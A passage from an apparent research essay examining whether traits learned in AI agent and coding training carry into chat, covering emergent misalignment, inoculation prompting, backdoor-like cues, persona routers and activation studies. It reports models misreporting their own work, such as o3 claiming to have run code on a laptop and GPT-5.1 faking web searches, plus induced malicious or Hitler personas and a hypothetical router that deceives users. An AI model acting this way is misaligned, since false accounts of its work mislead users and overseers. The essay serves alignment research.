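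The calculation with three workers only partly explains these results. It would predict that the coding character's malice rises steadily with the number of bad examples. But GPT-4o's average misalignment rate barely rose between 20% and 90% insecure code, and on some questions misalignment peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. These dips were larger than the variation between training runs and have no good explanation yet.

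### Chat training after the bad behaviour

Developers might train an agent first and correct its behavior afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues tested a small version of this by fine-tuning GPT-4o first on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful chat. After all 10,000 examples, misalignment was close to zero on the ordinary questions. With the Python-string prompt it was 0.41%, and most of the misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern, as did GPT-4o when the chat examples came from another source.

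A cue still made a difference, but 0.41% is small compared with the 25.0% that the mix with 90% insecure code had produced under the same prompt. Later training on chat therefore removed nearly all the misalignment from coding-style prompts too. This fits a shared character better than two fully separate ones, because correcting a separate chat character should have done little to the coding one.

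Mixing insecure examples with chat examples seems to preserve the bad behaviour much better than training on them in sequence. In a mix, the insecure examples keep reinforcing the behaviour in their own format while the chat examples suppress it elsewhere, whereas in sequential training that reinforcement ends when the insecure examples do. The experiments didn't match the amounts of data across the two arrangements, so this explanation is likely but not certain. If it is right, whether agent traits stay in agent work depends partly on whether developers train for both settings at once.

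### Prompts that excuse the behaviour

Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 models trained on the "educational" version of the insecure code could still give misaligned answers, although training on that version had seemed to show that permission protects the Assistant's character. The average rate of misaligned answers rose from near zero to 7.1% when the standard questions were put inside a message that mentioned preparing materials for a class and said the answer would not intentionally contain errors. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without the message.

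In the three-worker example, a permitted act doesn't change the probability of malice, so there should have been no learned malice for the cue to elicit. The result suggests that permission weakened what the training taught about the character and tied what remained to the classroom wording. However, GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, with a rate of 0.3% under the same message.

Inoculation prompting deliberately permits an unwanted behavior during training, usually with one fixed instruction. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan and colleagues describe a toy case in which every training response is in Spanish and in capital letters. If the training prompts say "You always speak in Spanish," the model learns to use capitals but still answers in English when the instruction is absent. The method is meant to let a model learn a useful skill from flawed data in the same way, without also learning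 the bad behavior in that data.

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Harmless system prompts, including one that described the model as a truth-seeking AI, later made it misaligned, but they did not do this to the original model or to models trained on secure code. Prompts that encouraged political incorrectness had an especially strong effect. The system prompts they tested also included the training instruction, and the highest rate of misalignment under any of them was about 31%.

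In another case, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 questions whose answers matched details of Adolf Hitler's life, mixed with about 3,000 harmless examples. The 90 questions all included an unusual formatting instruction, and the trained model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used that formatting. The researchers then retrained it with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of ten such models called themselves Hitler at most 1% of the time without a system prompt. The rate was close to 100% when the roleplay instruction was restored, and it was substantial even with the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

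The Hitler result is hard to interpret. The prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" also brought out the persona, but it raised the rate to 69% in models that had never received the inoculation instruction, so inoculation can't fully explain that prompt's effect. Results also varied widely between training runs. A different instruction, to answer as a well-known twentieth-century person, confined the persona to prompts with similar meanings.

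### Whether the wording matters

If training ties a trait to an instruction because the instruction was always there, it should also tie the trait to an irrelevant sentence that was always there. Riché and Warncke (2026) tested this in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, mostly on Qwen2.5 models. They call a trait conditionalized on a pattern when it is substantially stronger with the pattern than with varied prompts that lack it. Across seven setups, they compared inoculation instructions with sentences unrelated to the trait, such as a fact about the rotation of Venus.

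The irrelevant sentences suppressed at least some traits in most of the setups. When the researchers trained a model on insecure code, one of these sentences significantly reduced emergent misalignment. Even training with Qwen's default system prompt and testing with "You are a helpful assistant." reduced misalignment compared with using the same prompt for both. Fixed inoculation instructions often suppressed good traits as well as bad ones. In a version of the Spanish and capitals experiment, the instruction weakened both traits, not just the one it named.

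The researchers also replaced the fixed instruction with thousands of rephrasings, to make it a less reliable cue. Desired traits usually came back, but unwanted ones often did too. If the instruction had worked only by giving permission, rephrasing it should have made little difference, because every version still gave permission.

In the Spanish and capitals setup, however, irrelevant sentences made the traits spread more, and the attempt to replicate a coding experiment was inconclusive. Each plotted result came from a single training run. Some inoculation instructions also specified exactly what the dataset taught, so the model may have had little left to learn. Riché and Warncke conclude that inoculation, when it works well, mainly suppresses the unwanted trait, and that general conditioning also contributes, by an amount that varies with the setup.

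Results from other groups also suggest that the instruction's meaning matters. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that a strong inoculation instruction cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in experiments on three 6.9-billion-parameter models. Instructions that called for the trait worked better than placebo prompts, and some of the protection remained even when the instruction was present during testing. A model that had learned the whole trait but showed it only when given the instruction should have lost its protection in that test.

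*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* finds that similarity in wording to the training instruction only partly predicts which prompts bring the behaviour back. Prompts were more likely to do so when they put the network into an internal state like the one the instruction had produced. This fits the suggestion in *Story Imprinting* that behaviour attaches to internal states. It also means that a chat containing no code could bring out an agent's trait if the network represented the conversation as similar work.

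Some later proposals try to make the cue narrower. Standard inoculation puts the same instruction on every response, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes adding it to only part of the data. Inoculation has a further problem in conversation. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that the technique rarely got models to correct a user's false claim about greatest common divisors. To stop being sycophantic, a model has to reject the claim and supply the right answer, and suppressing a habit doesn't teach it to do that.

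### Training on the model's own answers

In most of these experiments, the model imitated answers that another model had written. In RL, the model learns from its own attempts, which makes the training "on-policy". Dubiński and colleagues approximated this with supervised fine-tuning. They told models to answer trivia questions wrongly and collected the answers, one of which was that Mars is the eleventh planet from the Sun. They then trained each model on either its own answers or another model's, keeping the instruction to answer wrongly in place. They discarded every answer containing a word beginning with "a" so that a model would have something to learn from its own answers.

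When GPT-4.1 was trained on its own answers instead of Qwen3-32B's, the original instruction still produced misalignment on the standard questions 11.6% of the time, down from 21.6%. Instructions with a similar form but a harmless or opposite meaning no longer produced any misalignment. With a longer instruction that presented wrong answers as a game, training DeepSeek-V3.1 on its own answers lowered its rate from 18.4% to 2.1%, but the same change lowered Qwen3-32B's rate only from 16.1% to 15.1%.

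A finer comparison sorted answers into five levels by how improbable they were under the model being trained. In DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment under the instruction rose from 0.2% after training on the most probable answers to 8.7% at the fourth level, then fell slightly at the fifth. One possible reason is that a model that already lies about trivia when told to learns little from more of its own lies, so it gains less of a new trait that could be tied to a cue. On-policy training may therefore have weakened the conditional trait partly by changing the model less.

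The educational code gave a cleaner result. GPT-4.1 trained on vulnerable code written by Claude was misaligned 8.0% of the time under the classroom wording. When GPT-4.1 had written the vulnerable code itself, the rate was zero. A repeat that collected the code differently gave almost the same contrast. This supports the persona explanation, because the remaining misalignment seems to come from copying unfamiliar answers rather than from writing vulnerable code with permission.

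Written reasoning also helped. The researchers had Qwen3-32B reason before giving its wrong trivia answers and trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on the results. The rate under the instruction was 3.1% with the reasoning included and 6.3% with it removed, compared with 18.4% in the earlier experiment, where Qwen3-32B had answered without reasoning. Reasoning that mentions the user wants a wrong answer may work like an extra excuse. Even empty reasoning markers seemed to help, so part of the benefit may come from the format.

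Agentic RL normally involves both reasoning and on-policy learning, so it might tie traits to cues less tightly than the early experiments suggest. But these tests still used supervised fine-tuning on single answers, with no score and no tools. A later section covers RL experiments on coding tasks, which test this more directly.

### Habits that depend on format in released models

Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, looked for accidental cues in assistants that companies had released. The problem's name comes from how developers assemble post-training data in chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour. A chunk may also have its own vocabulary or layout, which the model can learn to use as a signal for the behaviour.

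To find examples, the researchers built a program that combines features of prompts, has a language model write prompts with those features, and scores the replies for a chosen kind of failure. Features that lead to bad replies become more likely in the next round. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect, then gave 13 as the correct answer. GPT-5.1 responded to everyday advice containing several "if" clauses by turning it into Python. When Gemini 3 was asked to analyse code whose comments contained signs of distress, it stayed on the task and called the comments distracting.

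The Gemini case comes closest to a difference between settings, and Murray and colleagues observe that models commonly become very focused on the task in coding contexts. Still, a single character could behave this way, just as a colleague absorbed in work might miss a remark they would have noticed over lunch. The search also looks specifically for failures, so it can't show how often ordinary users meet them. For most of the behaviours, though, the prompts it found still produced them tens of per cent of the time on resampling, and small changes of wording made little difference, so the failures weren't flukes.

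Released products rarely come with their training data, so the researchers traced causes in Tülu 3, an open model with public training data. Tülu 3 sometimes answered formally worded questions with unrequested code. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85% of those uses were in a single coding dataset. In one of its mathematics datasets, many prompts used LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and 65% of the responses used a Python mathematics package. Tülu 3 can't run that package, but adding LaTeX to a problem without changing its content made the model use the package 50% more often. The model then invented results, and its accuracy fell.

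This habit survived Tülu 3's later RL on math problems with checkable answers. Other early results from the same work suggest that RL can strengthen or weaken a habit learned in fine-tuning, so it does not reliably remove these cues.

Another experiment tested causation by changing the training data. Tülu 3's training included about 250 questions in the style of "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", with replies that corrected the premise. The trained model then wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Training with fewer of these examples reduced the error. Adding questions of the same form about true inventions also reduced it, because the model relied less on the format once it no longer predicted a false premise.

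These findings make it plausible that large, mixed training sets produce many behaviours that depend on format. They are weaker evidence for separate characters, because denying a true sum or inventing a program's output reveals little about a character's values. Apparent values did change in the experiments with insecure code and poisoned recipes, but those experiments used small datasets that researchers designed to be harmful.

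### Bad examples without a contrast

A proponent of a shared character can reply that traits do spread without cues when nothing in the training opposes them. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code alone as a comparison for their on-policy tests, and also quote the original team's figures for GPT-4o.

| Trained only on insecure code | Ordinary questions | Questions with a cue |
|---|---|---|
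| GPT-4o | 20% | 65% |
| GPT-4.1, code written by Claude | 57.7% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4.1, code written by GPT-4.1 | 28.7% | 44.5% |

The cue for GPT-4o evoked coding, while the cue for GPT-4.1 was the classroom wording, so the two models' results aren't directly comparable. In every row, though, a large part of the misalignment appears with no reminder of the training data. For GPT-4o, the rate without the cue is about a third of the rate with it. In the mix with 20% insecure code, the rate without the cue was less than a fiftieth of the rate with it.

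The two-setting calculation accounts for both results. Training on bad code alone provides no evidence against a shared character, so the trait carries into conversation to the extent that the model already assumed a single character. Adding good chat examples makes two characters the better explanation. A model could therefore start with one Assistant character and split it only where the training data conflict. Real assistants always get a great deal of chat training, which should favour a split for any trait that chat examples contradict.

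Behaviour alone can't confirm that a model has separate characters for chat and coding. A single malicious character who knew when to behave well would give the same answers as a good character in chat and a bad one in coding. The three-worker example leaves out this possibility, and including it would raise the probability that the same character speaks in both settings.

It's also unclear how far results with text formats apply to real agents. A terminal session, with tool definitions and thousands of lines of machine output, differs from a chat about a divorce far more than a Python string differs from an ordinary sentence. This gives the network many cues for distinguishing the two settings. But the settings also overlap. For example, a coding agent that explains a delay to its user is having an ordinary conversation in the middle of agent work.

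## The case that traits spread without a shared character

A habit can also pass from one setting to another without changing the character the model plays. The model uses the same weights in every setting, so an adjustment that makes a phrase or tactic more likely in one can make it more likely in others. Developers train new models on the outputs of old ones, which can copy a habit from one kind of conversation into another. A model may also learn a skill in agent work that is useful elsewhere, which is one way to interpret the RL experiments on coding in a later section. Giordani's explanation of emergent misalignment, that training on insecure code wears away earlier safety training, doesn't involve a new character either.

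Claude Haiku 4.5's habit of denying true sums shows what behaviour without a character might look like. In one case, the model reasoned that 3 + 5 = 8, denied it in its answer, then apologised and said it was true. Marks and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias towards answering "No" to yes-or-no questions about simple sums. They admit that people rarely reverse themselves like this over plain facts, but they guess that the network was trying, and failing, to portray someone both knowledgeable and wary of trick questions. A simpler explanation is that the model had learned a form of reply and used it even though it had just worked out the correct answer.

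### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that spread through a released product. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked OpenAI to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%.

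The increase was bigger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that most mentions of "goblin" came from Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy's system prompt described a playful mentor who undercuts pretension and enjoys the strangeness of the world. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions, so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response under Nerdy as elsewhere (0.667/0.025 divided by 0.333/0.975).

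To find the cause, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare RL training outputs that contained the creature words with outputs on the same tasks that didn't. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the outputs with the creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

This explained the goblins under the Nerdy prompt, the only place OpenAI had applied the reward, but goblins were also appearing without that prompt. OpenAI found that over the course of training, goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it.

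A general nudge towards a rare word would raise its rate by about the same proportion in every context. A language model gives every possible next token a score z and makes its probability proportional to eᶻ. If training adds the same amount δ to the score for "goblin" in every context, the odds of the word rise by a factor of e^δ everywhere. Because a rare word's odds are almost the same as its probability, its rate grows by about the same factor. With δ = 0.69, for example, the rate would roughly double, from 78 to 156 per 100,000 replies under Nerdy and from 1 to 2 per 100,000 elsewhere.

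A change of character could also have produced the rise. If the Assistant had become slightly more whimsical in general, it would have mentioned goblins more often in every kind of conversation. It should also have made more jokes and shown more enthusiasm for science without the Nerdy prompt, but OpenAI published figures only for creature words. The company found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The model may have learned each of these tics directly, because the reward favoured creature metaphors in general. The complaints about overfamiliarity may reflect a broader change in manner, though OpenAI doesn't connect them with the Nerdy reward.

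The view that characters are tied to cues explains why so many goblin mentions appeared in Nerdy replies, but it does not easily explain the rise elsewhere. Some of the concentration must also come from the prompt itself, which asks for playful language. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments with a "playful" prompt, goblin mentions were more confined to the training prompt than flattery or reward hacking was. That is compatible with what OpenAI saw, because Zhao and colleagues measured the gap between the rates with and without the training prompt, and two rates that differ by a factor of 78 are still far apart after both have doubled.

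The goblins are a verbal tic, which *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines as a recurring expression or pattern that has little to do with what the writer needs to communicate at that point. A fondness for a word is only weakly related to a speaker's values, so it could spread easily even if honesty or persistence did not.

### Old replies as new training data

OpenAI thinks training on the model's own outputs helped spread its habit of mentioning goblins. RL rewarded a playful style, some of the rewarded replies contained goblins, and the model began to mention them more often. The model's replies then went into the data for supervised fine-tuning, which made it still more likely to use the word. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin".

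The ChatGPT figures give a rough idea of how strong this effect could be. Suppose a developer collected replies in the proportions in which users received them, removed the personality prompts, and trained a new model to imitate the whole collection. Goblins would be about 2.9 times as frequent in the collection as in replies written without the Nerdy prompt (0.975/0.333), so the new model would use the word almost three times as often in ordinary conversation. OpenAI doesn't say how it chose the replies or whether it kept their prompts, so the real effect may have been quite different. But a habit that at first depends on a cue can appear without it if developers reuse the replies with the cue removed.

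GPT-5.5 is the closest thing to a test of this. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and the words "goblin" and "gremlin" became rarer in GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5.5 never offered the personality, yet it used them more than GPT-5.4 had. But its training started before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may have influenced it along with the reused data. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, which makes sense for a product but doesn't show how much the reward and the data each contributed.

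The habit also reached agent work. OpenAI's employees noticed it immediately when they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, and the company added an instruction to Codex's standing prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". The article also reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn in text characters and got something that looked more like a goblin.

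The goblins spread from chat towards agent work, but persistence learned from coding would have to spread the other way to affect a chat user. Traits may not spread equally easily in both directions. A coding agent explains its work in ordinary prose, where a phrase learned in chat can appear, but much of what a model learns in agent training concerns commands and files, which may come up less in chat.

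OpenAI also jokes that Codex is "quite nerdy", which suggests one possible explanation for the goblins there. If characters are tied to cues, a coding prompt may resemble the Nerdy prompt closely enough to bring out the same style. OpenAI gives no rates for Codex that would test this.

Overall, the case favours the explanation that the trait spread through shared weights and reused data. The prompt made mentions of goblins much more common, but they also increased without it. OpenAI reports no change in the Assistant's other traits that would point to a new character, though this is weaker evidence because OpenAI was looking for a verbal tic and had little reason to measure anything else.

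### Code that o3 said it had run

In April 2025, Chowdhury and colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published an investigation of a pre-release version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. In chats where it couldn't run code, o3 claimed that it had. In examples that Marks and colleagues cite, the model said it had run code on its own MacBook Pro, and it explained a mistake by saying it had miscopied a number that wrapped onto a new line on the screen.

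Training with tools could explain why a model would claim in chat to have run code when it has no tool for running it. If a model learns to solve problems with a tool that runs code, answers that follow a real run are more likely to be correct, so training reinforces the whole routine of running a program and reporting the result. The model might then report a result in the same way when the tool is missing. This would spread a habit from agent training into conversation without requiring the Assistant to have become a dishonest character.

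A later OpenAI model, GPT-5.1, picked up a related habit from a training fault, according to an OpenAI passage quoted by Jayjader, a forum user. A bug rewarded superficial use of the web tool, and the model learned to use the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. According to the passage, this "calculator hacking" made up most of the model's deceptive behaviour at deployment. But the habit spread less far than o3's claims would have if o3 had learned them from tool training, because GPT-5.1 still had the browser when it did this.

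*The Reasoning Trap* (2025) found that training without tools can also have this effect, contrary to what the tool explanation predicts. The study measured tool hallucination, in which a model acts as though it has a tool that isn't available. RL made this more common both on tasks with tools and on pure mathematics without them. The effect also appeared in models that had learned to reason by distillation (training on another model's outputs) and in models whose reasoning mode can be switched on and off. Control experiments suggested that the likely source was reasoning itself, more than RL in general or a decline in following instructions. So o3 might have made similar claims even if OpenAI had trained it only to reason.

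Neither kind of training explains the laptop. Marks and colleagues think the network draws on the many humans in its pre-training text to portray the Assistant, and sometimes portrays the Assistant as literally human. In another of their examples, a Claude model in charge of a small vending business promised to bring a customer's order by hand, and described the blazer and tie it had on. It's hard to think of a reward that would have taught it to say this.

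The two explanations are compatible. Training on tools or reasoning could make the model likely to claim it ran code when it didn't. When the user asks for details, there is no true account, so the model continues as a human programmer might. Those details would come from the human-like persona, which would predate the training that produced the false claim. On this reading, the o3 case supports the idea that a persona speaks in chat, but it isn't evidence that agent training changed that persona.

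An experiment could help separate a specific habit from a change of character. Researchers could train one version of a model with a code tool and another on the same problems without it, then ask both about work they couldn't have done. If both invented phone calls and library visits equally often, but only the first claimed to have run code, tool training would have added a specific habit. If the first version also invented more phone calls, it would have become more willing to make things up in general, which would look more like a change of character.

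### A mechanism that picks the speaker

A model could also pursue an aim that none of its personas has. Post-training might produce a simple mechanism that chooses which persona speaks, and that mechanism could learn whatever choices earn a high score. Marks and colleagues call this the router view. It lies between the idea that the network has goals of its own and the idea that all goals belong to the Assistant.

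Their main example is a model that developers train to keep users engaged. It might learn to do three things:

1. Keep a stock of Assistant personas with different personalities and interests.
2. Continually estimate how likely it is that the user is getting bored.
3. Switch to another persona when that probability is high enough.

This procedure searches for a persona that the user finds engaging. Even if each persona were sincere and had no interest in keeping the user online, the system as a whole would act as though it aimed to prolong the conversation. A developer who examined the personas one at a time would not find that aim in any of them.

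Deception could arise in the same way. Suppose a network can portray Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn to portray a version of Alice who lies about the Olympics, or it might usually speak as Alice but switch to Bob when the Olympics come up. In the second case, Bob's denial would be honest, but the user would still be misled about what the network knows.

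This difference would matter to anyone trying to detect deception from a network's internal states. One commenter suggested training a probe, a simple classifier that reads those states, on cases where the Assistant lies, then checking whether it also detects the switch to Bob. The probe might miss the switch if it doesn't involve any of the machinery the network uses to portray a liar.

Marks and colleagues expect a router to be crude compared with the personas it chooses between, perhaps no more than a pattern-matcher. It might therefore fail in situations unlike its training, and a developer could predict its apparent aim from the training objective. The model would still sound like some persona at every moment, because the router has no style of its own. The commenter who suggested the probe asked why there should be nothing between a crude router and a network with elaborate goals. One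 of the essay's authors replied that these were only points on a spectrum.

*Hopeful hypothesis, the persona jukebox*, another LessWrong post, describes a similar arrangement but reaches a more reassuring conclusion. In its account, a jukebox picks personas that fit the text so far and does not plan long-term. If it picks a persona who speaks no French, the model will not switch to French, even if switching would let an AI take over the world. But the jukebox only predicts text, while a router trained on a score would choose personas for their results and so could serve an aim without planning.

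Agent training could in principle produce a router that switches between personas. Suppose a coding agent succeeds more often if it writes like a cautious engineer at first and like a reckless one after several failed repairs. Training would reinforce that switch. The same switch might then happen in a chat that seemed to be going nowhere, making the assistant pushier even though neither persona aimed to wear the user down. However, a crude router might well not switch in chat, because a hesitant person gives very different signals from a failed test.

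Marks and colleagues offer the router as a possibility and don't report finding one. A commenter pointed out that researchers can easily train a model to change persona in response to a cue, so someone could build a router on purpose. The commenter also suspected that careless RL could produce one by accident. The experiments with poisoned recipes and Python strings support the point about building one on purpose. They don't show a router that pursues an aim, because the training data directly demonstrated how to behave with each cue.

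It would also be difficult to distinguish a router from a versatile character. Another reader asked whether switching between sets of rules might itself be a trait of the Assistant, like a professional's judgement about which role a situation calls for. The reader suggested looking at the model's mistakes, which should look like poor judgement if the switching belongs to a character. If it is a separate procedure, the model should sometimes drop a rule in a way that makes no sense for the character.

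### A coin that favours the preferred task

In the coin-flip test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the Assistant's preferences in text the Assistant wasn't writing. Heads led to the dice problem and tails led to the poisoning plan. When the model completed the user's message, it wrote heads 88% of the time and tails 1% of the time.

Because a model might favour the word "heads" regardless of the task assigned to it, Marks and colleagues paired each of five tasks that the model prefers with each of five that it avoids, and tested each pair with the preferred task assigned once to heads and once to tails. This gave 50 prompts. They rescaled the probabilities of heads and tails to add up to 1. Sonnet 4.5 favoured the outcome assigned to the preferred task across these prompts, and its base model typically did not. Post-training must therefore have introduced the difference, even though post-training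 concentrates on the Assistant's turns.

Marks and colleagues describe three possible explanations for this. On the shoggoth view, the network may have acquired preferences of its own that mirror the Assistant's. It may instead have learned to write stories in which events tend to go the way the Assistant would like, much as a novelist can give a hero good luck. One commenter called this an "authorial voice" that alignment training puts into the model. On the operating-system view, the Assistant's traits may have spread to everything the network writes, making other speakers a little like the Assistant too.

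Someone who believes in one shared character would probably favour leakage, because if the Assistant's preferences can affect a sentence in the user's turn, they should easily affect the Assistant's own turns in a coding session. Someone who thinks characters are tied to cues could reply that the test kept the usual chat format, including the label for the human speaker, so the cues for the Assistant remained.

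In another test, Marks and colleagues removed those cues by giving Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a numbered list of instructions for making anthrax, with no speaker labels. The model changed the subject every time. Yet post-trained models usually continue unlabelled text much as base models do. When Claude Opus 4.6 received "Please write me a poem about cats" as bare text, it treated the words as part of a programming notebook file and filled in the rest of the file's metadata. So the Assistant's avoidance of seriously harmful content persisted without the chat format, although its helpfulness did not.

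This pattern may have an explanation that doesn't involve a character. Marks and colleagues allow that post-training might add something like a content filter, which applies to all of the network's output whoever is speaking. Such a filter could explain the anthrax result, and perhaps much of the coin-flip result, since the model may just be avoiding text in which a harmful request goes ahead. Repeating the coin flip with pairs of harmless tasks, one the model prefers and a tedious one, would test this. The odds should stay close to even if the cause is a filter against harmful content, but they should still be skewed if a preference has spread beyond the Assistant's turns.

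## Whether coding, reasoning and conversation share an internal character

The coin-flip test only compares outputs, so it can't show whether the network represents the speaker in a coding session and the speaker in a chat as the same character. Researchers can get closer to an answer by studying activations, the numbers the network computes at each layer for each token. A trait or character often corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers.

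Such evidence can support three conclusions that are easy to confuse. The network may have a shared vocabulary of traits, so it represents kindness or persistence the same way whoever is speaking. It may have a shared default speaker, so the Assistant speaks in code, reasoning and chat unless the prompt calls for someone else. Or it may have a shared self-model, so the speaker represents itself the same way in every setting, including which words are its own.

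A model could call itself Claude in every setting and still have different values in each, just as a novelist can use the same vocabulary to describe a saint and a murderer without making them the same person. The worry that traits from agent training will carry into chat mostly depends on whether the settings share a default speaker.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) located the Assistant among 275 other roles, such as editor and jester, in three open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each role had five system prompts. Under each prompt, the model answered the same 240 questions, including how it views people who take credit for others' work, for a total of 1,200 answers per role. The researchers discarded answers in which the model hadn't taken on the role, then averaged the activations over all the tokens of the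 rest. They did the same for the default Assistant, using no system prompt or a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself".

The Assistant Axis is the difference between the Assistant's average and the average of the n role vectors:

a = h̄(Assistant) − (1/n) Σ h̄(role).

Projecting the activations from any reply onto this direction gives a single number, which is high when the model is close to its default character. The researchers also used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The first component was similar to the Assistant Axis, with a cosine above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model (1 would mean the same direction). The consultant and reviewer roles were at one end of this component, and the bard and ghost roles were at the other. The roles were in a similar order in all three models.

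Much of this arrangement seems to exist before post-training. Lu and colleagues found nearly identical components when they ran the same answers through Gemma's base model. Pushing base models towards the Assistant end made them describe themselves more often as therapists or consultants and less often as having a religious purpose. The Assistant seems to be built largely from helpful human characters, with later training adding facts such as that it is an AI.

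The axis also affects behaviour. When Qwen was told to be a debugger, it normally still gave its name as Qwen. After the researchers pushed its activations away from the Assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years of experience. They also tried keeping models near the default with a rule they call activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

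Here h is the activation vector at one layer, v is the axis scaled to length 1, and τ is a floor. Capping raises the projection ⟨h, v⟩ to τ if it is below τ and otherwise leaves it unchanged. In Qwen and Llama, capping reduced harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no loss on four tests of ability.

Lu and colleagues tested whether the character changes with the subject by running 100 conversations in each of four areas, with other language models playing the users. Each conversation lasted up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed in the Assistant's range when the user wanted help with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in discussions of AI consciousness. In one conversation, Llama eventually encouraged a distressed simulated user's wish to leave the world behind.

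This result for coding is weak evidence of a shared character. The axis measures distance from the default, and characters with opposite values can be equally far away. Lu and colleagues found that "angel" and "demon" were at similar distances, though the demon gave more harmful answers. A careful programmer and one who cheats on tests could also have the same position. Roles such as engineer and debugger are already near the Assistant end, so a model that had switched to a separate programmer persona might hardly move along the axis.

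In the coding conversations, a simulated user asked for help and the model replied without tools or terminal output, so this wasn't agent work. Of the three models, only Qwen had reasoning training, and the researchers turned off its thinking mode. The study therefore compares conversation topics, and its results don't cover the differences between agent work, reasoning and chat.

### Real coding sessions

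*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used 57 long, real agent sessions from 29 people who worked with Claude Code or Codex CLI, the coding agents made by Anthropic and OpenAI. The sessions ranged from 28 to 2,484 user turns, and most were software engineering. The largest comparison used one session with 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps. The researchers sampled it at 12 points and tested 23 models on it.

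At each point, the researchers copied the context, told the model to set the coding task aside and asked an unrelated question. They then discarded the copy so that earlier questions couldn't affect later ones. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 3 on how closely it kept to the usual assistant manner. For comparison, they replaced the session with meaningless filler of the same length and turn structure. The drift gap is the average score after the filler minus the average score after the real session.

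Seventeen of the 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30 points. When asked for its favourite programming language, one model said after the filler that it had none, but chose Python after the coding session. The gap was often present at the first measurement and didn't grow steadily as the session got longer. It also persisted after compaction, in which the agent software replaces older parts of the transcript with a summary.

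The coding context clearly affected how models talked about something else. Lu and colleagues could predict a model's position on the axis quite well from the user's latest message (R² between 0.53 and 0.77), but could hardly predict the change from its previous position (R² of 0.10). This suggests that a new subject should bring a model back to whatever position suits that subject. The two findings seem to conflict, but the studies measured different things. A model could return to the Assistant end of the axis and still keep a more direct manner from the work it had just been doing.

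Liking Python is also a small departure from the Assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* proposes that a persona consists of values that persist while style varies with the situation. If so, most of what Ding and colleagues measured could be one character speaking less formally. They define persona drift as a change in observable manner and don't claim that any internal persona has changed. Nearly all the models tested returned to their usual manner after a short inserted exchange that reminded them of their identity and showed them the expected format. Placebo exchanges suggested that much of this effect came from the interruption itself, which is hard to reconcile with a deep change of character.

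The comparison with filler also doesn't show whether agent work has an effect of its own. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects produced about as much drift as the original, so the particular history mattered little. But these were all agent sessions, and the filler was nonsense. A long, meaningful conversation about gardening might have loosened the model's manner just as much, which could be tested by comparing such a conversation with a coding session.

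Lu and colleagues measured activations, but not in agent sessions, and Ding and colleagues measured only the answers from their agent sessions. A more direct test would be to record activations during real agent sessions and project them onto the axis, though this would still miss differences in values between characters equally far from the default.

### A vocabulary for preferences

Two characters can want opposite things and still share a way of representing what they want. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, tested this by repeatedly offering a model two tasks and recording which one it carried out. From these choices they calculated a utility score for each of 6,000 tasks. They then trained a linear probe to predict the score from activations at the end of the task's prompt:

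predicted utility = w · x + b.

Here x is the activations, b is a constant, and w is a direction called the preference vector. For new tasks, predicted and actual preferences correlated at 0.87 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 in Qwen-3.5-122B.

The researchers trained this probe only on the default Assistant, then used it while the model played other personas. Its predictions correlated at +0.24 with the preferences of an evil persona, even though that persona's preferences correlated at −0.15 with the Assistant's. A probe that had learned only the Assistant's preferences should have done badly on this persona. Across seven personas, a probe trained on any one persona predicted every other persona's preferences better than the training persona's own preferences did.

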